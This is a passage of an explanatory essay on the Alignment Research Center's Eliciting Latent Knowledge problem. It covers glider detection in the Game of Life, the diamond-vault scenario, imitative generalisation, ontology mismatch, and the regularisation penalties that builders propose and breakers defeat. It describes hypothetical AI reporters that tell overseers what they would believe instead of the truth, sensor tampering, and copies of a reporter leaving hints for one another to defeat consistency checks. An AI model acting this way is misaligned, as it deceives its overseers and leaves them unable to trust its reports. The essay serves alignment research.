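This makes the argument about time more robust than the argument about length. It is also hard to save time by checking only some of the cells, because small differences matter so much in the Game of Life. The Waterbear's builder notes that a single missing glider can be fatal to part of the machinery, and that a look-alike part rarely produces the same result. Matching cells makes the translator slower than the simulator but still practical, since the extra time is small compared with the time the predictor already spends tracking every cell at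 every step of every history.

ARC could reply that the breaker can choose large objects with no regularity. Such objects are possible, which is enough under the rules of the game, but they would hardly ever appear by chance. If each cell starts alive with 10% probability, the chance that 50 particular cells all start alive is 10⁻⁵⁰. If a large object is common enough for humans to have a word for it, some process probably produces it repeatedly, and a description of that process may be shorter than a list of the object's cells.

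### Finding gliders without knowing the pattern

Christiano returned to the Game of Life in December 2022, in the Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life*. This version defines a glider as whatever usually causes a certain regularity in the readings, and it no longer gives the reporter a list of cell patterns.

The new humans are scientists with two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor watches one cell and fires when that cell is alive. Suppose each fires on 0.1% of steps. If they fired independently, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of steps, but the scientists find that this happens on 0.01% of steps, a hundred times as often. They guess that some object travels from A to B and call it a glider, without knowing that it consists of five cells.

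The scientists train a model that reproduces the readings, including this correlation. Internally, the model fills a grid at random, with 10% of the cells alive, and runs the rules for 1,000 steps. ARC looks for an explanation of the correlation inside the model using a heuristic argument, which estimates a probability by treating events as independent unless there is a specific reason not to. Treating every cell as independent predicts no correlation. The estimate improves greatly if ARC adds that the five cells of a glider sometimes appear by chance (about 0.004% of the time), that nothing blocks the glider's path, and that it reaches B 100 steps after A.

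This explanation also works as a detector. When the sensors fire in a new case, the scientists check whether those events happened in the model. If they did not, something else caused the readings. The scientists can use the explanation without understanding it. In a comment on the Alignment Forum copy, where he posts as paulfchristiano (2022), Christiano said that they could follow it if they wanted to, but that the essential thing is for their method to look inside the model.

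Other causes can produce the same readings. The Alignment Research Center imagines that gliders account for 99.99% of the correlation and that acorns, small patterns that grow for a long time, account for the rest. The scientists require an explanation to cover at least 99.9% of the correlation in the training data. If any such explanation fails to cover a new case, they flag the case as possibly not a glider. An explanation that leaves out acorns still covers 99.99% of the correlation, so they would flag every acorn.

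They might also flag too much. Any new case has some feature that was rare in training, and an explanation restricted to cases without that feature would cover nearly all the training data but not the new case. ARC hoped to rule out such artificial restrictions but had not settled how. The glider gun, a pattern that emits a stream of gliders, poses another difficulty. Its gliders are real, but in the explanation gliders appear by chance at the start, so the detector would probably flag these as well. ARC suggested looking for the *latest* common cause of the two sensors firing, which would be the glider itself and not whatever produced it. ARC was unsure whether this would work, and without it the scientists would have a detector of unusual events, not of gliders.

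The direct translator of 2021 has no such trouble with a glider gun, because it looks only for the right cells. Christiano had come to think that this was the wrong test for most concepts. For example, a strawberry's colour, shape and flavour normally occur together because of how strawberries grow. In a perfect atomic copy, they occur together because of the copying machine, so the new approach does not count the copy as a strawberry. Christiano became convinced that this was the right result, though at first it looked to him like a bug. He compares the case to one in which an AI is asked to move him somewhere, and it kills him and creates a copy at the destination.

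His approach would also reject a berry from a plant grown from a synthesised copy of a strawberry's genome, though most people would probably call it a strawberry. This strictness about copies helps an owner who wants to know whether the diamond on the pedestal is the original, but it could produce many false alarms on ordinary questions.

The new approach also avoids the original argument about length, since it doesn't require listing an object's cells. It does still require finding the explanation inside the model, and ARC's post doesn't estimate how much harder that becomes as objects get larger.

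## How a mismatch arises, and why better labels do not remove it

In the Game of Life example, ARC stipulates that the predictor works with cells and the humans with objects. In the vault example, Christiano and colleagues reach a mismatch while trying to improve the labels. Their first strategy fails because the human simulator and the direct translator agree on every scene that an observer can judge correctly. The obvious remedy is to find scenes that would fool an observer but for which somebody still knows the right answer, and the builder tries three ways of getting them.

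### Labels from the person who set the trap

A trusted person could operate the vault's actuators by hand and try to fool the people watching. The operator would then write the labels, since they know what really happened.

The operator has an advantage over an observer because the operator starts from an idea and builds a plan around it. Suppose the camera has 100 software vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that any of them was exploited, and concludes that nobody tampered with the camera. Observers who think of three vulnerabilities at random will miss the one the operator exploited 97% of the time. A reporter that simulates such an observer makes the same mistakes, and training now penalises it for them.

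The breaker responds with a more thorough reporter, which still does inference in the human's net but does the best inference it can, like an observer who checks all 100 vulnerabilities. The operator devised the trick using the human's net and could have explained it to the observer, so a good enough search of that net will find it. Some tricks may be too hard to find, such as an encrypted message that no observer could decode. But Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor would also fail to recognise these tricks, so the direct translator would get them wrong too. This assumes that the reporter searches the human's net about as well as the predictor does inference in its own. ARC acknowledges that it skips over some subtleties here.

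If the assumption holds, the two reporters again agree on all the training data. They disagree when the vault's AI uses knowledge that no human has. For example, ARC imagines an attack that exploits an unfamiliar fact about transistors to corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless. Checking the 100 known vulnerabilities would not reveal this attack.

ARC argues that a reporter that predicts the operator's labels would still predict "no tampering", even if it notices that no human operator could have planned such an attack. A human who produced those actions would probably have stumbled on them by chance and been as surprised as any observer. ARC grants that chance is not really the best explanation of such actions, but a better explanation could be worse, for example that someone has assassinated the operator and a more intelligent AI is now making the decisions.

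The story assumes for simplicity that everyone shares one net, but it also works if people know different things. Developers can ask each person to label the cases that person understands, and "the human's net" then stands for their combined knowledge. The breaker needs only a fact that none of them knows.

### AI assistants and the computing budget

If the problem is that people don't know enough, they could learn more. Christiano and colleagues call everything people do to improve their nets "doing science", from reading a book to running an experiment. People might not keep up with a fast-learning AI unaided, so the builder's second proposal gives them AI assistants.

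The assistants might themselves be misaligned. Proposed ways to prevent this include debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling. Roughly, they train an AI only on tasks that it can split into smaller and smaller parts, until a person can judge the smallest parts directly. ARC is not sure that any of these methods works, but assumes for the sake of argument that they do and that the assistants honestly describe what they find. Christiano had already worked on the obstacles to debate and amplification, and thought the most severe difficulties remained even under this assumption.

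With such assistants, the operator could learn the relevant facts about transistors, carry out the attack and label it correctly. A reporter that used the original human net would get the label wrong, no matter how thorough its inference was.

The breaker next argues that some knowledge might be much easier to acquire by gradient descent than by science. Gradient descent, which adjusts a model's parameters in small steps to reduce its loss, produced the predictor's net, while science produced the human's, and the steps of the two processes don't correspond. ARC's example is a future version of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A model that could also explain why a particular protein folds as it does might take far more compute to train.

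Under ARC's rules, a solution may use only a little more computation than the unaligned benchmark. Suppose training the predictor takes 100 units of computation and the budget allows 10 more, but training assistants that could teach people everything the predictor knows would take 300. People would then have to use much weaker assistants. The new bad reporter does its best inference in the best net that people could come to understand within the budget. Neither the people nor their assistants would find a mistake in its answers during training, but it would miss any attack that relied on knowledge missing from that net.

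Unlike the previous counterexample, this one depends on the computation budget. With unlimited computation, people might eventually learn all the information the predictor has, in which case the breaker could not construct this counterexample.

The counterexample also assumes, without proof, that gradient descent can learn things that groups of people doing science cannot. ARC says the builder could win by showing that this is false. But it doesn't see how the builder would do this, or how to catch out a breaker who said "no" whenever asked whether people could have learned some fact by a particular method. That is enough for the breaker to win the game, but it is not evidence of how large the gap between science and gradient descent is.

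### Adopting the net that predicts best

Gradient descent is good at learning about the world, so perhaps people could use its results. The third proposal relies on imitative generalisation, a method that Beth Barnes worked on with Christiano at OpenAI. Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, explains it with photographs of dogs. Every husky in the labelled photographs stands on snow, but some huskies in the unlabelled ones stand on grass. A network might learn that white pixels in the bottom half mean "husky". This rule fits the labelled photographs perfectly, but any person would find it implausible.

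The method uses that human judgement. Let z be a set of written instructions for labelling dogs, and let xᵢ and yᵢ be the labelled photographs and their labels. The method searches for the z that maximises

log P_H(z) + Σᵢ log P_H(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

The first term measures how plausible a person finds the instructions. The second measures how much probability the person would give to the correct labels when following the instructions. Nobody has time to judge every candidate set of instructions, so models learn to imitate both kinds of judgement, and developers retrain them on fresh human judgements as the search moves to new candidates. People then use the highest-scoring instructions to label the new photographs, and a final model learns to imitate their labelling.

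Suppose "a husky is a large, fluffy dog like a wolf" and the rule about white pixels fit the labelled photographs equally well. If people give the first a prior probability of 1 in 100 and the second 1 in 100,000, the first ends up 1,000 times as probable as the second. This is in effect a Bayesian update that starts from a person's prior instead of a network's built-in biases.

In ARC's version, z is a change to the human's Bayes net. The search looks for the change that best helps people, working with AI assistants, predict what happens next in a video, and it penalises changes that people find improbable. It uses about as much computation as training the benchmark would have. If this works, people get the best net that can be found with that much computation, including knowledge that science would have been too slow to find. An operator can then use the new net to run the vault and label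 the results, and the bad reporter from the previous round will fail to match some of those labels.

In the worst case, the net that predicts best has no variables for "diamond" or "robber", although the builder hopes that the search will leave those variables unchanged and just add something about transistors. The operator could then forecast the video extremely well without being able to tell whether the diamond was in the room, and could label only the video. A variable called "diamond" might also remain but with a different meaning, which would be worse if nobody noticed. ARC calls this counterexample ontology mismatch.

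Barnes gives a small example of this change in meaning. Some knowledge is hard to put into words, so z could instead be a neural network with notes saying what each part detects. A note that called the snow detector a husky detector would fit the training photographs just as well as a correct one. Barnes hopes people would recognise such a note as implausible from the network's structure, for instance because the parts that detect ears, tails and fluffy coats had no effect on the supposed husky detector. This check relies on people recognising ears and tails inside the network, so they could not use it on a net that had discarded all the familiar variables.

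The method has other problems, and Barnes calls it "more of a research proposal than an algorithm". Searching over long texts is hard, and a model of how people would predict with a given z might take more resources to train than a model that predicts directly. Christiano and colleagues set these problems aside to show that the method fails even if it runs as intended. Because they want a solution that works in the worst case, they also set aside the more hopeful possibility that people will need gradient descent only for narrow topics, such as transistors, that people could add to their existing picture of the world.

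People would have some help, because they would have the net itself and could watch it make predictions. ARC compares this to aliens handing us the code of the simulation we live in, along with a renderer that shows us walking around and talking. Working out the rules from inside might have taken us tens of thousands of years, but matching the code to familiar objects might take only a few. The right match might even be obvious once somebody found it.

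ARC is not satisfied with this hope. It wants a procedure, even one too slow to use in practice, by which people could recognise the right match in any net, but it doesn't have one. Without it, people can label the scenes they understand, but a reporter that does inference in their best net will fit those labels as well as the direct translator does. ARC's next strategies therefore add penalties on how the reporter works.

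### Three kinds of mismatch

Christiano and colleagues use "ontology identification" for the case where the predictor does inference in a probabilistic model that somehow corresponds to the human's, and the main difficulty is finding the correspondence. They describe three forms the mismatch could take.

In the standard example, people and the AI use different physics. People might describe the world as rigid bodies and fluids while the AI models it as atoms, or people might use today's particle physics while the AI models vibrating strings. ARC finds this picture useful but doesn't think it very likely. If it did happen, scientists might do better than gradient descent by studying how the new structures make up the old ones. A suitable penalty on the reporter would also probably make the correct translation fairly easy to pick out.

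The AI's concepts could also be at a higher level than ours. ARC imagines an AI that makes long-term predictions from unfamiliar principles about memes and sociology, without referring to the beliefs or preferences of individual people. The AI would still have to predict what individuals say on camera, so ARC thinks a translation is possible. But it may be less straightforward than with atoms, because the positions of all the atoms determine where the diamond is, while facts about a whole society may only partly determine what one person wants.

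ARC worries most about a messy mismatch, in which people might not recognise the AI's concepts as abstractions. The AI might mix its beliefs about the world with rules of thumb for how to think, or reason directly from a tangle of correlations with no hierarchy. ARC's evidence in 2021 was that researchers could recognise some structures inside large language models but could not recognise many others. ARC thought models might become harder to understand as they reached and surpassed human abilities. It also thought it plausible that the models used mostly human concepts that researchers had yet to locate. Researchers have since studied this question experimentally.

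ARC's most detailed examples, which have a variable for every point in space or every cell of a grid, are of the physical kind. ARC considers this kind of mismatch unlikely and comparatively easy to translate, so a strategy that worked on these examples might still fail on a messy network. A set of variables with tidy rules may not even be a good description of such a network.

ARC guessed that ontology identification might be anywhere from 5% to 50% of the remaining difficulty of eliciting latent knowledge. Much of the rest could come from predictors that do their own learning or planning while they run, because these inner processes might contain knowledge that the outer reporter could not read.

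### Earlier versions of the problem

The idea is older than ARC. The earliest account that Christiano and colleagues know of is *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) by Peter de Blanc, who worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). De Blanc considers an agent whose goal refers to things in its current ontology. For example, an agent that knows classical physics might have the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new ontology may not include atoms, in which case the goal would no longer have a clear meaning.

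One way to avoid the problem is to define the goal in terms of what the agent perceives, since the set of possible perceptions stays the same when the ontology changes. De Blanc rejects this because people care about the outside world, and the agent might manipulate a signal that only represents it. He instead looks for a function φ that maps each state of the new ontology to a probability distribution over states of the old one. If U is the utility function on the old states, the agent can evaluate a new state s by U(φ(s)), the expected utility under that distribution.

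He chooses φ by a criterion based on bisimulation, the idea that each model should be able to simulate the other. Let ψ be a second function that translates from old states to new ones. To predict the effect of an action in the new model, one can translate the current state into the old model with φ, apply the action there, and translate the result back with ψ. This should give nearly the same answer as the new model does directly, and the same should hold in the other direction. The translated states should also predict the same observations. If the matrix Tˣ gives the effect of action x, and the matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state, with 0 for the old model and 1 for the new, the aim is to minimise

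Σₓ [ KL(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + KL(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) ] + KL(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + KL(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over the columns of the matrices. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra matrix in each of the last two terms, and the sizes then don't match. The terms here follow his description in words.)

De Blanc tried this method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations. The agent can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. The best result from ten runs of a simple search maps each end to the same end and splits the new corridor's middle location about equally between the old corridor's two middle locations. The agent therefore still goes to the right end, as hoped. The translation loses some information, since translating the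 middle location into the old ontology and back returns the same location only about 28% of the time. He calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large ontologies.

Christiano and colleagues object that de Blanc's criterion has the same fault as the human simulator. The criterion favors a translation that makes the old model's predictions correct, so if somebody has tampered with the sensors to make a bad situation look like a good one, it translates the bad situation as the good one. In the corridor, for example, a screen at a new location might show the view from the right end, and the agent's moves there might have the same visible effects as they would at the right end. The old ontology has no screens, so the closest match is the right end, and the agent gets full utility for standing in front of the screen. De Blanc did not claim to have a method that worked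 in the worst case.

MIRI's researchers continued to work on how to translate goals stated in terms of a human's model into goals that an AI can use in its own model, which they called the ontology identification problem. ARC says anyone who thinks ARC's own problem is important should give MIRI's researchers significant credit.

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) reached a similar question by studying human values. He models a person as an agent with a causal Bayes net and a utility function, and observes that most of what people care about is latent. For instance, people want others to be happy, not just to look happy. The problem is to find which things in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to these latent variables, and to define "correspond". Some of the variables may correspond to nothing. A person might care about the happiness of ghosts, but an AI that wanted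 to help could not make them happy because ghosts do not exist. Trees are more hopeful, because they are a repeating pattern that even an alien with a very different model could recognise and use for prediction.

Wentworth also describes the dilemma that makes imitative generalisation fail. If the AI uses the human's model, its predictions may be poor. If it uses a better model, that model may not contain the variables that the person's values depend on. ARC regards the pointers problem as essentially the same as ontology identification. A follow-up post, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), separates several related problems that readers had been treating as one.

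### What ARC left out

Christiano and colleagues consider only a model trained by gradient descent, whereas de Blanc's agent changes its ontology as it learns. They think this is mostly a difference of framing. They also consider only questions that already mean something to the person asking and that have an unambiguous answer for anyone who understands the situation, such as whether a diamond has been stolen. Earlier work often aimed for a translation good enough to judge borderline cases and unfamiliar kinds of future. If a thief quickly swaps the diamond for a fake, it has clearly been stolen. The answer is less clear if the thief replaces its carbon atoms one at a time over many years, so they would not use that case to reject a proposal.

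The restriction also allows the AI to leave some things unexplained. Suppose tiny machines in Bob's brain make him say "7" when Alice asks for a random number. People have no explanation for such a choice beyond randomness, so ARC would accept "it was random" as an answer. But if the machines make him say "Paris" when she asks for the capital of France, people would normally explain this by saying that Bob knows the answer. The AI would then be clearly wrong to report that he said it because he had learned it at school.

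ARC thinks there is a good chance that answers to plain questions would be enough to use powerful AI safely. People could use these answers to check that they will still be safe and able to think for themselves tomorrow, and let their future selves work out harder questions about what they want. If it became unclear whether people were alive and healthy, something would already have gone wrong, so ARC doesn't need the AI to settle such cases.

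The weak point is manipulation that people can't recognise. ARC imagines a ten-second advertisement so well designed that a person who watches it decides, five years later, to devote their life to making paperclips. The person would never see anything wrong, and a reporter that answered only plain questions would have nothing to report. ARC suggests comparing this outcome with what would have happened if the person had seen other advertisements. In nearly all of those cases the person would not care about paperclips, which would make the actual outcome suspicious even if nobody understood how the advertisement worked. But the AI would then have to say what would have happened under other circumstances, and Christiano and colleagues think this might remain an open problem even if somebody solved the narrow version of their own problem.

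## How the breaker turns a mismatch into a failure story

Since better labels leave the two reporters tied, the builder's next idea is a regulariser that makes the human simulator pay for the way it works. Training then minimises

total loss = question-answering loss + λ × penalty

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. With perfect labels, the first term is zero for both reporters, so training picks the one with the lower penalty. Christiano and colleagues try five penalties and find a counterexample to each. They don't write down a general recipe, but the counterexamples follow roughly the same steps:

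1. Work out what the human simulator pays under the proposed penalty. It takes only the actions and the footage from the predictor, so its cost depends mainly on the human's net.
2. Work out what the direct translator pays. It has to find the human's variables inside the predictor's net, so its cost depends on both nets.
3. Find a property of the nets that raises the translator's cost but not the simulator's, and exaggerate it until the translator costs more.
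4. Add a plan that fools the human. The simulator, which training now prefers, reports that the diamond is safe although the predictor's variables record a theft.

If the plain simulator pays too much, the breaker can first modify it to make it cheaper.

The builder could try to prevent the mismatch by rewarding the predictor for using human concepts. A commenter suggested this under *Prizes for ELK proposals*, in which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced a contest for new strategies. According to the replies, ARC penalises the reporter instead because training it might cost only 10% as much as training the predictor, so doubling the reporter's cost would add only another 10%. Restricting the predictor to human concepts could make its forecasts much worse, and developers who didn't restrict theirs would then have better systems.

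### Length

The simulator has to contain a method of inference and the human's whole net, including all the relationships between variables, while the translator needs only a function for each human concept. A penalty on complexity might therefore favour the translator. Many such penalties exist, such as weight decay, which pushes a network's parameters towards zero. Christiano and colleagues don't choose between them because they think the same counterexample defeats essentially all of them.

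The builder can increase the translator's advantage by training a separate reporter to answer only one question, such as where the diamond is. The translator then needs functions for only a few concepts, while the simulator still needs the entire human net. Even one trustworthy answer would be useful, because developers could require a more general reporter to agree with it.

A very large predictor net defeats this penalty. Suppose the question is how many people are in the room. If the predictor models rigid bodies, the function that counts people may be short. If it models molecules, atoms or fields, the function has to work through more and more layers, and eventually becomes longer than the whole human net. The same argument applied to cell patterns in the Game of Life. ARC grants that the example is unrealistic and that the breaker couldn't add layers forever, because the physical world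 has finite complexity. It still considers the penalty defeated, since other kinds of mismatch could also make translation complicated, which it thought might already be the case for the neural networks of 2021.

### Computing time

The simulator has to do inference in the human's net to answer even one question, while the translator can look up what the predictor has already computed. A penalty on the reporter's computing time might therefore work where a penalty on length fails.

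A large predictor net is a problem here too, because the translator may have to read many variables. Suppose the net has 10¹³ variables and an answer depends on one in a thousand of them, so the translator needs about 10¹⁰ operations. If inference in the human's net takes 10⁸ operations, the simulator is a hundred times faster than the translator. But the translator is a hundred times faster if the training questions are hard enough that the simulator needs 10¹² operations.

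One reader asked why reusing the predictor's work wouldn't make the translator shorter as well as faster. According to a reply on the Alignment Research Center's announcement, it can do both, but it can't shorten the translator by more than the length of the human's net. It can save as much time as inference in that net would take, which can grow as computers get bigger.

The breaker therefore needs inference in the human's net to be fairly easy on the training questions. Some questions are much harder, but those the predictor can't answer either, such as what an encrypted message says, don't give the translator an advantage. The builder needs questions that are hard to answer from the footage but that the predictor has answered and somebody can label correctly. There must also be no easier way to speed up the simulator.

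Christiano and colleagues say that this counterexample leaves much more hope than their earlier ones. They can't rule out that a clever dataset would make translation the fastest method. They would also be happy with a weaker result, in which the fastest reporter contained a translator but didn't always use it. They think the hardest part is finding any training problem for which translation is a useful part of the solution.

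### Late variables

The predictor computes the forecast footage after all its other variables. The simulator needs the footage, but the translator needs only variables computed earlier. The builder can therefore penalize the reporter for all the computation that went into each variable it reads. The penalty must also cover the reporter's own computation, or the reporter could read the predictor's inputs and rerun everything else without penalty.

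Suppose a thief takes the diamond and leaves a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen rips long after the thief has gone. The translator can report the theft as soon as the predictor has inferred it. The simulator can't answer until the predictor has inferred the rip, because what the human believes depends on whether the screen rips.

The breaker responds with a case in which the predictor can infer what the human will believe before it can infer what is true. A reporter penalized for each variable it reads does best to read them gradually and stop once it has enough evidence for an answer. An honest reporter would answer "safe" only after finding good evidence that the diamond will be in the room. A reporter that reads fewer variables gives that answer after finding evidence that *either* the diamond will be there *or* the human will believe it is. Suppose a very competent thief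 rigs the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the predictor has inferred that the camera is rigged, it can predict that the human won't see a theft, though it hasn't yet determined whether one will happen. The second reporter stops there and answers that the diamond is safe.

Training will favour this shortcut only if it saves computation on the training data. A commenter on the Alignment Research Center's announcement noticed that the report gave no example of such a saving on training data free of tampering. ARC replied with an example, which it credited to Mark Xu. In it, whenever the diamond is in the room at one moment, a moment later either it is still there or something so confusing has happened that no labeller can be confident. The confusing cases don't get into the training data, so a reporter that finds the diamond at the earlier moment can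 say that it is there at the later one without checking.

The commenter gave another example. The predictor has a variable for each moment that records whether a theft happened then, and one more that combines these to record whether a theft ever happened. If the variable for the final moment always matches the combined one in training, a reporter can save time by reading only the final moment's variable. ARC accepted this as a valid counterexample to the time penalty too. It thought there were ways to deal with such accidental regularities but hadn't worked out the details.

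This penalty fails, but the bad reporter in the story still translates honestly much of the time and only occasionally takes a shortcut. If people knew the shortcut, they could remove it and keep the translator. Christiano and colleagues hope to use imitative generalisation to learn the translator and the shortcuts separately. They thought it plausible, though less than 50% likely, that improved penalties would force bad reporters to contain a translator in most cases.

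### Working with many predictors

A translator is specific to one predictor. It might check for the diamond by testing whether the 38th and 187th variables are equal, which would give gibberish on a predictor where those variables meant something else. The simulator works with any predictor that represents the footage in the same way. The builder can therefore penalise a reporter according to the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with.

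The logarithm connects this penalty to length. Suppose specifying the predictor takes 1,000 bits, but only eight possible predictors work with a given reporter. Anyone who has the reporter can then specify the predictor with three more bits, which saves 997. A long translator might be worth its length because it also helps describe the predictor.

Let d be the length of the translator in bits, h the length of the simulator, p the length of the predictor's description, and s the number of bits that the translator saves. If each reporter pays for its own length plus the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with, then

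translator pays d + p − s

simulator pays h + p

With d = 1,200, h = 500, p = 1,000 and s = 997, the translator takes 1,203 bits and the simulator takes 1,500, so the comparison favors the translator.

The builder might try to widen this gap by giving more weight to the number of predictors. The breaker then has the simulator memorise the predictor. Before answering each question, the simulator spot-checks the predictor at random and gives a nonsensical answer if it isn't the one it memorised. The simulator now works with only one predictor, so its penalty is h + p however much weight the builder gives to the number of predictors. The spot check takes almost no computing time.

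The breaker needs a predictor with a short description to beat the translator. The translator can't save more bits than that description contains, so its total is at least d bits, and it loses to the simulator if d is greater than h + p. If p falls to 100 in the example, the translator's total is at least 1,200 bits and the simulator's is 600.

Because nobody could count all the predictors that a reporter works with, Christiano and colleagues propose searching for the simplest alternative predictor that gives plausible answers when combined with the reporter, and penalising the reporter if this alternative is much simpler than the real predictor. They warn that the search might find a predictor that predicts with certainty that nothing interesting ever happens, since its answers would all look plausible. So the plausibility check would have to cover conditional probabilities, such as how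 likely tampering is if somebody has entered the room. The reporter might also lower its penalty by making the search difficult, so the details of the search algorithm matter.

ARC thinks this penalty has significant promise when the reporter is much less complex than the predictor, which it says seems to be typical. The counterexample depends on a case where the reporter is not much less complex.

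### Inconsistency across inputs

Each of these penalties is computed from one input at a time, but the builder can also compare a reporter's answers across many inputs. Suppose two plans and their footage are nearly identical, but tampering is obvious in only one of them. A reporter that mentions tampering only in that case may be repeating what a human would notice. The negative correlation that feature X produced between tampering and a successful defence is a subtler sign of this. Christiano and colleagues sketch an algorithm in which developers run the predictor many times, collect the reporter's answers to a question, and ask a human how implausible the pattern is.

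The simulator gives the most convincing answer to each input separately. If it has no information about which other inputs the human will compare, its answers have to hold up under an enormous number of possible comparisons. ARC relates this to a result in complexity theory about a weak verifier who questions powerful but untrustworthy "provers". A single prover can work out the most convincing thing to say, but two provers who can't communicate need answers that stay consistent whatever the verifier asks each of them, and even exponential time is generally not enough to construct these. The verifier can therefore check many more claims with two provers. ARC hopes that comparing inputs might similarly make honesty the easiest policy.

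The breaker responds with a reporter designed to look consistent. It starts with the simulator's answers and looks for suspicious correlations they would produce. For plans with feature X, it would change some answers to report tampering and a successful defence together more often, without contradicting the footage. It might even look more consistent than the translator, whose answers can seem implausible to a human with mistaken beliefs.

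The direction in which this reporter should change its answers depends on whether the human over- or underestimates how often the diamond will look safe. Running the predictor many times to find out could take longer than honest translation, so ARC suggests that the reporter could use an intermediate model instead. If the human's net has size N and the predictor's has size 10¹² × N, a model of size 2N might reveal the human's errors with very little computation.

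One commenter on the Alignment Research Center's announcement doubted this. They argued that a vault using a hack too advanced for the intermediate model would produce correlations the reporter couldn't anticipate, and they found it strange that doubling the human's net would correct most of the human's errors. Someone replied that the largest net might not predict much better than one of size 2N, and that the most suspicious correlations should come from the human's biggest errors, which are also the easiest for a slightly better model to find. This is plausible, but it is a guess about how errors are distributed. The person who replied also agreed that it was unclear how to extend the counterexample to a check that always gave the translator the lowest expected penalty, but suspected it was possible.

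Another commenter suggested that the reporter could also cheat by leaving hints in its environment for copies of itself that are answering other questions. ARC called this an important family of counterexamples that its report hadn't really addressed, and said it would definitely pay $50,000 for a proposal whose only weakness was this one.

Christiano and colleagues say their argument against consistency checks is very far from watertight. They suspect that some way of cheating always exists, because otherwise the checks alone would determine the truth, but they think some check might make cheating much slower than translation. They first thought the core of the problem was to find any loss function that preferred the translator. After working through these penalties, they were no longer sure there was a fundamental difficulty.

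### Nine properties at once

The Alignment Research Center collected its counterexamples into nine properties for its contest, and a new strategy had to withstand all nine at once. The right-hand column shows the kind of proposal each property mainly blocks.

| Property | Proposals it blocks |
| --- | --- |
| The ontologies differ so much that the correct translation is arbitrarily complex | Penalties on length |
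| The human's net is simpler than the predictor's, by an arbitrarily large margin | Penalties on length |
| The predictor's net is arbitrarily large, and single human variables depend on a constant fraction of it | Penalties on computing time |
| The simulator can match the translator's answers in training with arbitrarily less computation | Penalties on computing time |
| The predictor can sometimes tell what the human will believe before it can tell what is true | Penalties on late variables |
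| The predictor's net has a short description, simpler than the human's net by an arbitrarily large margin | Penalties on working with many predictors |
| Some plans lead to tampering that the predictor foresees but that doesn't look suspicious to the human | Closer inspection of the footage |
| After tampering, there may be no further action that reveals it | Later checks |
| Some undetectable tampering has nothing in common with detectable tampering that a human could recognise, and its early steps can't be used to tamper detectably | Learning from tampering that people can detect |

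A builder could also win by showing that some of these properties are impossible or contradict one another. None of the nine specifically targets consistency checks, and ARC says the most plausible surprise would be a way to make its loss functions computationally hard to cheat, perhaps with such checks.

In the list, the human's net is simpler than the predictor's because it is smaller, and the predictor's net is simpler than the human's because its description is shorter. For example, a Game of Life grid of 1,000 × 1,000 cells over 1,000 steps is a Bayes net with a billion variables, one for each cell at each step. After the first step, every variable depends on nine variables from the previous step through the same rule, so a few lines describe the whole net. A human net with 10,000 variables and a separate ten-line rule for each is 100,000 times smaller, but its description is 100,000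 lines long.

But the rules are only part of the description. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues note that a good predictor also needs a probability distribution over starting states. That distribution has to encode the fact that rooms often contain arrangements of atoms that are people, and it includes all the predictor's information about human psychology. If the predictor models people well enough to predict how they reason, its description presumably can't be much shorter than that of the human's net. A realistic predictor would then lack the sixth property in the table, at least if we take that property literally.

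ARC doubts that this saves the penalty on working with many predictors. The simulator also specifies how people reason, so it shortens the part of the predictor's description that deals with people just as much as the translator does. If r is the length of everything else in the description, the breaker needs d to be greater than h + r, however long p is. But r covers all the predictor's other knowledge about starting states, such as how buildings and cameras work, and could be very long in practice. ARC mentions that a predictor might instead start from simple conditions out of which people evolve, and would treat this as a case of a predictor that does its own learning. ARC says the question isn't completely settled.

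A short description and an arbitrarily complex translation are also in some tension. Suppose a procedure of length c could find the correct translation from the two nets. A program containing both nets and this procedure would be a translator, so the shortest translator could not be much longer than h + p + c. The breaker needs d to be greater than h + p, but d could exceed it by only about c. The gap can be arbitrarily large only if no short procedure identifies the correct translation. ARC doesn't know of one, so the properties may well be compatible. Even if one exists, the program containing it might be far too slow, in which case a penalty on computing time would rule it out.

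Christiano and colleagues try to use this idea to shorten the translator. The reporter could store a few facts about diamonds, for example that they are rare, hard and sparkly and come from the Earth's mantle, and search for a function that fits those facts. It would then not have to store a function that recognises diamonds among quarks. But the human simulator fits the facts too. The builder needs a simple way to exclude it from the search, and ARC doesn't know whether there is one.

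Finding one example with all nine properties is also hard. In the Game of Life, whether a glider is in a particular square at a particular time depends only on the cells in that square. As the grid grows, those cells become a smaller fraction of the net, so the breaker has to make the objects grow with the grid to keep translation slow. ARC advises builders to test each new penalty on a concrete case with all the properties, but its announcement doesn't provide one.

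### Get what you train for

The Alignment Research Center's announcement also gives the breaker a general strategy, called "get what you train for". If a builder proposes a loss function L, the breaker considers a model that chooses its outputs to minimise L. The builder must explain why training wouldn't produce that model, or why the proposal works even if it does.

The commenter's version of the reward for human concepts, for example, would give a predictor a high score if researchers studying its "digital brain" found it easy to understand and full of interesting things. The reply was that the predictor would simply have a lot of neurons designed to look interesting. The builder could require those neurons to play a real part in the predictions, but ARC had no workable definition of playing a real part.

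To think about such cases, a replier suggested imagining that we draw reporters at random from a giant barrel and keep the first one that does perfectly in training. If a bad reporter in the barrel would also do perfectly, the builder has to explain why the real training process wouldn't find it. The builder can't just say that nobody showed the reporter how to cheat, because nobody shows it how to translate either.

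### The 2022 contest

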